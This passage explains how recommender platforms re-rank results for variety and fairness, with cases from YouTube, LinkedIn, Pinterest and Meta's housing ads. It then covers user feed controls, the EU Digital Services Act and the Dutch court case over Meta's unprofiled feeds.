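The scores described so far mostly rate each item by itself, so a page can fill up with near-identical videos, or with job candidates of one sex. Re-ranking corrects this by reordering the scored list to account for the other items on it, without changing the model's predictions. YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest have done this on their live services without losing engagement. Meta's version for housing ads made their audiences more balanced, but the ads also cost advertisers more and reached fewer people.

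### Penalties for similar items

A simple method fills the page from the top down. For each place, it picks the remaining item with the highest value under a rule called maximal marginal relevance:

value = relevance − a × similarity to the most similar item already on the page

Suppose the top place has gone to a video about making pasta, with a relevance of 0.90. Another pasta video has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first. A video about telescopes has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first. Each remaining video's score is its relevance minus a times its similarity. If a is 0.5, the second pasta video scores 0.43 and the telescope video 0.65, so the telescope video comes next. If a is 0.2, the scores are 0.70 and 0.68, so the second pasta video comes next.

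A determinantal point process judges whole sets of items. It treats each item as an arrow, which is longer for more relevant items, and the arrows of similar items point in similar directions. The chance of choosing a set is proportional to the square of the volume that its arrows span, which mathematicians calculate as a determinant. For two items:

determinant = (relevance of A × relevance of B)² × (1 − similarity²)

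The two pasta videos score 0.12 together, while the top pasta video and the telescope video score 0.39. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) explains that the two-item determinant is a relevance term minus a similarity term.

With more items, a determinant can detect repetition that the simpler rule misses. Suppose a page has a cooking video and an unrelated astronomy video, and the next candidate, about meals in orbit, has a similarity of 0.7 to each. The simpler rule penalises the candidate for only one of those similarities. The determinant accounts for both (1 − 0.7² − 0.7² = 0.02), so the candidate contributes almost nothing new.

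There are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten items out of 100, so engineers add one item at a time, always the one that increases the determinant most. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) made this much faster in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*. But selecting items this way gives every user with no history the same first page, which limits what the system can learn from them. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025), a study for the French app pass Culture, therefore draws sets at random with the probabilities above, on the assumption that this helps exploration.

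### Variety on YouTube from 2018 to 2026

In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tested a determinantal point process for re-ranking YouTube's live homepage. It substantially increased engagement in both the short and long term, so the old page had been too repetitive even for a company that wanted only engagement. The result doesn't show whether viewers became interested in more subjects.

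YouTube later tested re-ranking by what a viewer wants from a visit. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, trained a model to estimate whether someone would prefer a channel they had never watched or a familiar one. After filling each place, the system updates this estimate as if the viewer had rejected the video there. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to want a new channel or a familiar one, and the top video, from a new channel, would satisfy 40% of viewers who want a new channel and none who want a familiar one. Assuming the viewer rejects it lowers the chance that they want a new channel from 50% to 37.5%, so a familiar channel becomes more likely to get the next place.

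In a long live test, this raised the number of daily users by 0.05%. It also raised a measure of enjoyment, which combines viewing time, survey answers and other signals, by 0.09%. Viewers also watched videos on more topics. As the researchers made the re-ranking stronger, variety kept rising and predicted relevance kept falling, but the number of daily users peaked at an intermediate strength. *CAViaR* (2023) reported larger gains on Facebook's video service with another method, which estimates how much a lack of variety reduces engagement with each item. Engagement rose by 1.7% and daily users by 1.5%.

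By February 2026, YouTube was also correcting for familiarity. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, explain that people tend to give higher ratings to familiar content, so models learn to predict higher ratings for it. YouTube now divides some of its predicted ratings by the average prediction for equally familiar videos:

adjusted rating = predicted rating ÷ average predicted rating at that level of familiarity

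If a video from a favourite channel has a predicted rating of 0.8 and the average for such channels is also 0.8, its adjusted rating is 1.0. A video from an unknown channel has a predicted rating of only 0.6, but the average for unknown channels is 0.5, so its adjusted rating is 1.2 and it ranks above the first video.

Ren and colleagues report that the share of viewing time spent on content new to the viewer rose by 0.83 percentage points, while total viewing time stayed about the same. But the printed 95% confidence interval, −0.08 to 0.10, doesn't include 0.83. The method's three other results have the same problem, so either the estimates or the intervals must be wrong. A competing method in the same test, which reduces the influence of popularity inside the model, produced a gain of 0.86 points with a consistent interval of 0.72 to 1.00. The size of the first method's effect is therefore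 less certain than the fact that it was launched.

### Calibration to a person's past interests

Calibration aims for a particular mix instead of as much variety as possible. Suppose a viewer wants a drama on 70% of evenings and a comedy on the others, so their history is 70% drama and 30% comedy. On any evening, each title in the genre they want has a 30% chance of appealing to them, and titles in the other genre have none. Without information about which genre they want that evening, every drama has a 21% chance and every comedy 9%, so a list sorted by accurate predictions will contain only dramas.

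Calibration gives each genre its share of the history. If the titles appeal independently of one another, the two lists compare like this:

| List of ten titles | Average number that appeal | Chance that at least one appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dramas | 2.1 | 68% |
| Seven dramas and three comedies | 1.7 | 84% |

The calibrated list produces fewer successful recommendations, but it halves the number of evenings when the viewer has nothing to watch. Ranking each title accurately can therefore still produce a poor list.

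To calibrate a list, engineers can measure how far its genre mix is from the history and reduce the list's total relevance by a penalty for that distance. One measure adds up the differences in each genre's share and halves the sum. For the ten dramas it is ½ × (|100% − 70%| + |0% − 30%|) = 30%, which means three of the ten titles would have to change to match the history.

A calibrated list can still be narrow, because its target comes from the person's history, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. If a feedback loop has made someone's history 99% cooking, a calibrated list will also be 99% cooking. Penalizing similar items would do more to return astronomy to the list.

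### Minimum counts in LinkedIn's talent search

The same idea can apply to people, with each group's share of some population as the target. LinkedIn used it in Recruiter, its candidate search service for employers. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe the method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*.

For each search, the system finds everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria and calculates the share of each gender among them. It then sets limits for the top candidate, the top two, the top three and so on, because recruiters pay most attention to the top of the list. For each of these groups, it multiplies each gender's share by the number of places, then rounds down to get a minimum and up to get a maximum. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the system gives the next place to that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, the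 place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender is still below its maximum.

Suppose 60% of qualified candidates are men and 40% are women. The model gives the best five men scores from 0.95 down to 0.91, and the best two women scores of 0.90 and 0.89.

| Length of list | Minimum number of men | Minimum number of women | Candidate added | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | Highest score |
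| 2 | 1 | 0 | Man, 0.94 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Woman, 0.90 | Women below their minimum |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Man, 0.93 | Highest score |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Woman, 0.89 | Women below their minimum |

Without re-ranking, the model would have listed five men. With four or more groups, several can need the same place in the list at once, and the method may then leave one of them below its minimum. Geyik and colleagues prove that this can't happen with two or three groups. They also give a slower method that always meets the minimums because it accounts for later places before filling each one.

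LinkedIn tested the simpler method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom kept the old ranking. The share of searches in which every gender met its minimum throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. The most underrepresented gender typically had about 77% of its target share of the top 100 places with the old ranking and about 99% with the new one.

With the new ranking, recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. These totals show that the new ranking didn't discourage recruiters, but not whether recruiters contacted or hired more women. LinkedIn then gave it to all Recruiter users.

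### Skin tones on Pinterest

Pinterest, where people save pictures of things such as clothes and hairstyles, wanted its results to show a range of skin tones. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's tests from 2020 to 2023. An image-recognition model estimated the skin tone in each picture, and the system re-ranked results in categories such as fashion and beauty.

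The company first made a separate list for each range of skin tones and took the best remaining picture from each list in turn. It later switched to a determinantal point process, which can keep a much more relevant picture near the top even if a similar one is already there. It measured variety mainly by the share of searches or other requests whose top results included every skin tone range.

| Part of the site | Change | Requests showing every range | Engagement |
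|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2020 | Taking turns | +250% | Rose |
| Related products, 2020 | Taking turns | +270% | No clear change |
| Home page for new users, 2021 | Taking turns | +650% | No clear change |
| Related products, 2022 | Determinantal point process instead of taking turns | Fell slightly | Clicks and saves rose by more than 5% |

These are relative changes, so an increase of 250% could mean a rise from 2% of searches to 7% or from 20% to 70%. They still show that the old rankings could have been more varied with little or no loss. The 2022 test shows that the choice of re-ranking method matters too, since Pinterest gave up a little variety and gained a good deal of engagement.

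Re-ranking can only use pictures the system has already fetched, so Pinterest also changed how it collects candidates, for example by setting aside the best matches in each skin tone range so they weren't dropped. For related products, this raised the variety measure by 8% among the candidates but by only about 1% in the final results. Neither step can help if people have uploaded few suitable pictures showing darker skin.

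### How Meta's system adjusts ads

Meta had to address who saw its housing ads after the US government sued it over the kind of discrimination that ad experiments had found. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but settled in June 2022 and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. According to the Justice Department, Meta also stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System mentioned earlier, which is meant to even out the delivery of housing, job and credit ads.

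Imana and colleagues explain how it works. Variance here means the distance between the audience that an ad reaches and the audience that it could have reached. For gender:

variance = ½ × (|men's share of the ad's views − men's eligible share| + |women's share of the ad's views − women's eligible share|)

A group's eligible share is its share of all ad views, for any advertiser, in the target audience over the past 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% and an ad gets 40% of its views from men, the ad's variance is 10%, so a tenth of its views would have to move from women to men. The calculation is the same as for the ten dramas.

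While an ad is running, the system measures its variance and changes the advertiser's bids to reduce it. In the earlier auction example, a woman didn't see a job ad because its total value was 3.0 cents (2.0 of them from its bid) and a rival's was 3.5. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 would raise the job ad's total value to 3.6 cents, and she would see it. A higher bid can also make up for a rival that pays more to reach women, so the method works whether the gap comes from predictions or prices.

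The part that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance figures to choose whether to raise or lower the bid. It doesn't receive the viewer's race or gender. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

The settlement requires that, among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81.0% by estimated race. Every four months, Meta sends figures for each housing ad with at least 300 views to the consultancy Guidehouse. Meta proposed Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse recalculates the results but has no access to Meta's internal data and gets no information on costs, so it can find mistakes in Meta's calculations more easily than mistakes in the underlying data.

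### What balanced ads cost

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running six ads, for products such as hair care and golf, with and without the housing label that turns the system on. They made 36 comparisons, each between two identical ads that had a budget of $20 and ran for a day.

In all 18 comparisons that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was less to correct. The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system on. This makes those ads look close to the target almost by definition. But the system brought the audiences of very different ads close together, which is good evidence that it has an effect.

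With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The settlement doesn't forbid this outcome, called levelling down, in which the gap closes without the disadvantaged group gaining anything.

The settlement doesn't require Meta to reach more people either. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal numbers of views, so the ad's variance by gender can be zero. The targets also count small and large ads equally, so a target of 81% lets Meta leave out 19% of ads. Using data on political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculate that the largest 19% account for 79% of all views. They claim only that the rules would let Meta exempt its largest ads, not that it does so.

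The researchers also tried splitting each $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. Landlords and employers can't target their ads this way, but Meta could split the budget for them.

As the earlier comparison of labels showed, the system did much less for job ads. A credit label worked no better. Meta has no legal targets for job or credit ads. It also planned to include ads for insurance and other financial products from early 2025. The Justice Department said court oversight of the settlement would run until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then, or with what targets.

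### When the platform has to guess people's groups

Pinterest labelled pictures and did not try to guess its users' ethnicity. A job site or an advertiser can't do the same, because the groups that matter there are groups of people. Platforms often don't know which group someone belongs to, and guesses that are mostly right overall can still be badly wrong for small groups.

Suppose 80 of 100 candidates belong to group A and 20 to group B, and the system guesses the group correctly for 80% of each. It will label 16 members of B correctly, but it will also label 16 members of A as B. If the site then reserves places for B, about half of them will go to members of A. The site's figures will still show that B has its full share, because they are based on the same guesses. Asking people directly would be more accurate, but some won't answer.

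### Fairness targets that conflict

Even with perfect data, someone has to choose the fairness target. LinkedIn's method roughly follows equal opportunity, which requires qualified people to have the same chance of appearing near the top whatever their group. Demographic parity requires the top results to match the group mix of all candidates, regardless of their qualifications.

Suppose half of a site's members are women, but only a quarter of the members who meet the criteria for an engineering job are. Equal opportunity gives women 25 of the top 100 places and demographic parity gives them 50, so no ranking can satisfy both. Equal opportunity is easier to defend for a single search, but it accepts the recruiter's criteria as they are. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken employment, women who took time off to raise children don't count as qualified, and equal opportunity does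 not correct for that.

A group can also get its fair share of places without getting its fair share of attention. In the five-person list above, women had 40% of the places, the same as their share of the pool, but they were in third and fifth place. Under the logarithmic exposure formula that Singh and Joachims used, the average woman on that list gets 35% less exposure than the average man. Equalizing exposure would sometimes mean putting a woman above men with higher scores. That is unfair if the scores measure ability accurately and fair if they reflect prejudice, and we can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

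### What happens after retraining

Re-ranking doesn't change the model, so the model's biases remain. In the earlier example, readers clicked on 10% of the posts they saw from group A and 9% of equally good posts from group B. If a site alternates between the groups, their exposure becomes almost equal, but the click rates in the new log are still 10% and 9%. A model trained on that log will make the same predictions, and B will drop to the bottom again when the site stops re-ranking.

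A remedy can also stop working while it is still in use. Suppose engineers multiply B's predictions by 1.11 to cancel the gap. If the gap widens after retraining, so that the predictions are 10% and 8%, B's adjusted figure will be only 8.9%, and its posts will fall behind. LinkedIn's minimum counts don't have this weakness, because they apply to the finished list regardless of the model's scores. YouTube's correction for familiarity avoids it by continually learning new averages.

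Researchers rarely check how long such gains last. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and found only 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining or on live users. Thirteen of the 24 measured only performance, such as clicks or accuracy, not fairness. According to the review's table, ten of the 24 included a live test, and seven of those ten measured only performance. One of the seven, a 2023 trial on a video service, calibrated recommendations by popularity.

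Stoecker and colleagues warn that remedies that work at first can fail in the long run. Their evidence is a simulation of a social network's suggested connections by Akpinar, DiCiccio and colleagues (2022), which shows a risk but not how often such failures happen on real platforms. Some gains may grow over time. When YouTube tested re-ranking by what viewers wanted, the increase in the number of topics people watched grew during the test, even though the model estimating what they wanted was retrained every six hours. That test measured variety, not fairness between groups. LinkedIn's fairness test lasted three weeks and Pinterest's tests lasted three to eleven weeks, too short to show the effects of years of retraining.

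## User controls and feeds without profiling

With the remedies described so far, a company or research team decides what the ranking should aim for. Platforms can also let users decide, through buttons, settings or a switch that turns personalisation off. Some of these controls replace the ranking and others barely affect it. Little is yet known about how many people use the strongest controls.

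### From a button to a different feed

| Control | What the user supplies | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | One negative reaction | The scores of similar posts, slightly |
| Topic settings | Subjects to show more or less often | The mix of subjects |
| Instruction in ordinary language | A written request | Subject, tone or source, if the system interprets it correctly |
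| Unprofiled feed | A choice of another feed | The whole order of the feed |
| Outside feed on Bluesky | A choice of another feed's builder | The whole order and the pool of posts |

A click on "not interested" is at most one entry in a history that may contain hundreds of likes. The model also has to infer whether the user objected to the subject, the author or the tone. Users can similarly report an Instagram post as spam or false news, but Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* says only that the system "will try" to show them less content like it.

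In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, tested YouTube's feedback controls with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. The most effective control also had the clearest meaning, but it can't stop other channels' videos on the same subject. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't remove whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. The company has changed its recommender greatly since then, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

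Topic settings give the system a clearer signal of what a user wants. iPhone in Canada's *Instagram Hits 3 Billion Users, Adds TikTok-Style Feed Controls* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Instagram announced a page that lists a user's inferred interests and lets the user add or remove them. The settings applied first to Reels, Instagram's short videos. But users can't use a list of subjects to ask for less anger, or for football without transfer rumours.

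In 2025 and 2026, several platforms began letting users express such wishes in ordinary language, for example "more woodworking, fewer angry posts". A language model could turn the first half into a search for more woodworking posts and the second into a scoring penalty, like the hostility term described earlier. If the system only reorders posts it has already collected, the request for woodworking will fail when none of them are about woodworking. An auditor could test whether an instruction works by giving it to one of two otherwise identical accounts and comparing their feeds over several weeks.

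### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria by which they recommend content. If a platform offers more than one ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the feed. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one option without profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict characteristics such as a person's interests. The European Commission describes this as a right to opt out of personalised recommendations.

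The law doesn't specify what should replace the profiled feed. On Facebook and Instagram, the alternative shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. TikTok's alternative mixes videos popular in the user's area with those from followed accounts, according to Tubefilter (2023). This feed doesn't select videos based on the user's own clicks, but popularity still depends on other users' clicks, so popularity bias remains. Kalra's experiment in India, the closest large test of such a feed, reduced use of the app but did not measurably change political attitudes.

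The Act also requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly outside audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditing firms used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure themselves. An auditor using these methods can confirm that a switch exists and works on the day of the visit, but can't determine how the recommendations change over weeks of use.

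Auditors also can't rely on a platform's own explanations of its recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". Solarova and colleagues propose using automated accounts to test compliance instead, a method some of them also use in their own research.

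### The Dutch case against Meta

In April 2025 four civil-society groups complained that Meta made its unprofiled feeds hard to find and prevented users from making them the default (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2025). One of the four, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, then sued Meta in Amsterdam. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the case in detail. Facebook and Instagram switched users who chose the unprofiled feed back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved between its sections.

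On 2 October 2025 the court ruled that this broke the law. It reasoned that someone who moves to another section of an app hasn't decided to undo their choice, and that having to choose again each time wears people down. It ordered Meta to make the unprofiled option directly and easily accessible, and to keep it on until the user changes it (DLA Piper, 2025). Meta had two weeks to comply before fines of €100,000 a day began, according to The Record's *Dutch court rules Meta violated European law*.

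Bits of Freedom had asked for an urgent ruling because of the Dutch election that month. Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. As Fabbri points out, Meta would never have had to comply if the court had accepted both arguments. The court rejected them, but Meta obtained an extension to 31 December and made the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the election. About 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March.

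Meta appealed, but withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). It continued to dispute the urgency and the deadline. In March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts.

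Bits of Freedom spent months testing the apps. Meta often showed different groups of users different versions of the interface, so the testers couldn't easily tell a fault from an experiment or a refusal to comply. The group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in August, concluded that Meta now appeared to follow all of the court's orders. This is fairly strong evidence because Bits of Freedom was Meta's opponent in the case. The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands and governs access to the unprofiled feed, not its content.

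### Stated preferences and actual use

Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an August article on a YouGov poll, suggests that frequent users learn to like the algorithm. People who already like algorithmic feeds may also use social media more. The article also reports a strong link between age and the preference for chronological order, which could explain part of the difference if heavy users tend to be younger.

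Platforms say that behaviour contradicts such polls. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and others have repeatedly said engagement falls when people get the chronological feed they claim to want. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says it falls by half, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. In 2024, Social Media Today quoted Mosseri as saying that in earlier tests of a feed with only followed accounts, some people were happy with it and many forgot they were using it, but use declined over time.

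These figures come from a company that earns money from engagement, though the experiments on Facebook and X found effects in the same direction. The figures don't establish what people want. Someone who wants to spend less time on Instagram may consider a shorter visit a success. The averages may also include many people who would never have chosen the feed. Mosseri's remark about forgetting suggests that many users have no strong preference and keep whatever they are given.

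The default setting matters because it affects how often people use a chronological feed. When Instagram brought back chronological feeds in 2022, users had to select them each time, The Next Web reports. Suppose 46% of users prefer such a feed but remember to select it on only one visit in three. If everyone visits equally often, about 15% of visits will use the chronological feed, and a company that looked only at its usage data could conclude that few people want it.

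The best available figure on how many people use a chronological feed comes from X, which offers one alongside its algorithmic feed. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Even the regulator, the European Commission, lacked such figures for the EU. According to Fabbri, the Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research that included how often people switch to an unprofiled feed.

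Australia will require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one with personal recommendations or one with only the accounts they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). The choice is for people over 16, because Australia bans younger users from social media. Parliament passed the law in November 2026, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). It takes effect in 12 months (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). The campaign group behind the idea now wants the same law in Britain (Channel 4 News, *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, 2026). If platforms publish users' choices, the data will show how many people choose each feed when neither is preset, although the wording of the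 notification could affect the result.

### Feeds built by outsiders on Bluesky

Bluesky users can choose among feeds that anyone can build. Each time someone opens one, Bluesky sends their identifier to the builder's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky puts no limits on the list, so the builder controls the entire ranking. Brady and colleagues relied on this openness for their election experiment. Graze, a tool for making feeds without writing code, hosts thousands of these feeds.

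Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe a Bluesky feed they built at Cornell Tech. It takes posts from the accounts a user follows, keeps those about academic papers, and shows them newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. After its launch in March 2025, the feed averaged 1,029 users a day without advertising or payment. Bluesky had over a million daily users that October, so roughly one in a thousand used the feed.

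About half of the people who tried the Skygest feed more than five times hardly returned after the first week. The rest used it almost as much 16 weeks later as in their second week. Greenwood and Garg also report that people interacted with more posts about research after adopting the feed. But people chose the feed themselves, and some may have adopted it because their interest in research was already growing.

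Even in this chronological feed, users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never rose above fifth place. Position bias probably explains at least part of the difference, though the newest posts may also be more appealing because they are new. Users can't remove position bias by switching off the ranking model.

A feed like Skygest shifts control from the platform to the feed's builder, whom users also have to trust. Greenwood and Garg publish their code and their rule for including posts, but Bluesky doesn't limit what other builders put in their feeds. Users can at least leave a feed they dislike without losing their friends or their posts.

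### Narrower feeds by choice

People can use their new control to make a feed narrower. One study gave readers of political news sliders for the topics and the political slant of their articles. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, recruited 102 Americans in late 2021 for sessions of about an hour. Half of the participants could only vote articles up or down. The others could also move the sliders, which had a large effect on the ranking:

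score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the slider settings

The website AllSides had rated the articles from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), and the researchers measured a feed's extremeness as the average distance of its articles' ratings from zero.

| Feed at the start | Change in extremeness, votes only | Change in extremeness, votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
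| Least extreme third | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Middle third | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Most extreme third | −0.01 | −0.40 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a moderate level of extremeness. The limits of the scale could also produce this pattern. A feed that starts near the maximum has little room to become more extreme, so even aimless use of the sliders would tend to move it towards the middle. Each figure is based on about 17 people, and the differences between the two groups would not meet the stricter threshold that the researchers give to account for testing four hypotheses on each measure.

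The result on political diversity was clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of the articles fell by 0.16 with votes only and by 0.17 with sliders. A less extreme feed can easily be less diverse. Five articles spread evenly from very liberal to very conservative have an average extremeness of 1.2 and the highest possible diversity, while five centrist articles score zero on both. Someone who moves every slider to the centre gets only moderate news.

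The sliders made people more aware that their articles lacked variety. But the system sent participants to the slider page after every five articles, and again if they rejected three in a row. On a real site, people would have to find the page themselves, so the study can't show how many would use it.

An unprofiled feed can also be narrow, because it depends on whom a person follows. Earlier recommendations may have led them to some of those accounts, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. Skygest is narrow on purpose, and one user welcomed it because their main Bluesky feed had filled up with politics. People can keep several feeds and switch between them, so one narrow feed doesn't have to limit everything they read.

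User controls do much less to reduce bias against the people who make or appear in content. A feed with only followed accounts gives a new musician no audience beyond existing followers unless somebody shares the musician's work. A reader who avoids posts by one ethnic group can use topic settings or a custom feed to avoid them completely. A woman who never saw an advertisement for a sales job can't use these controls to request it.
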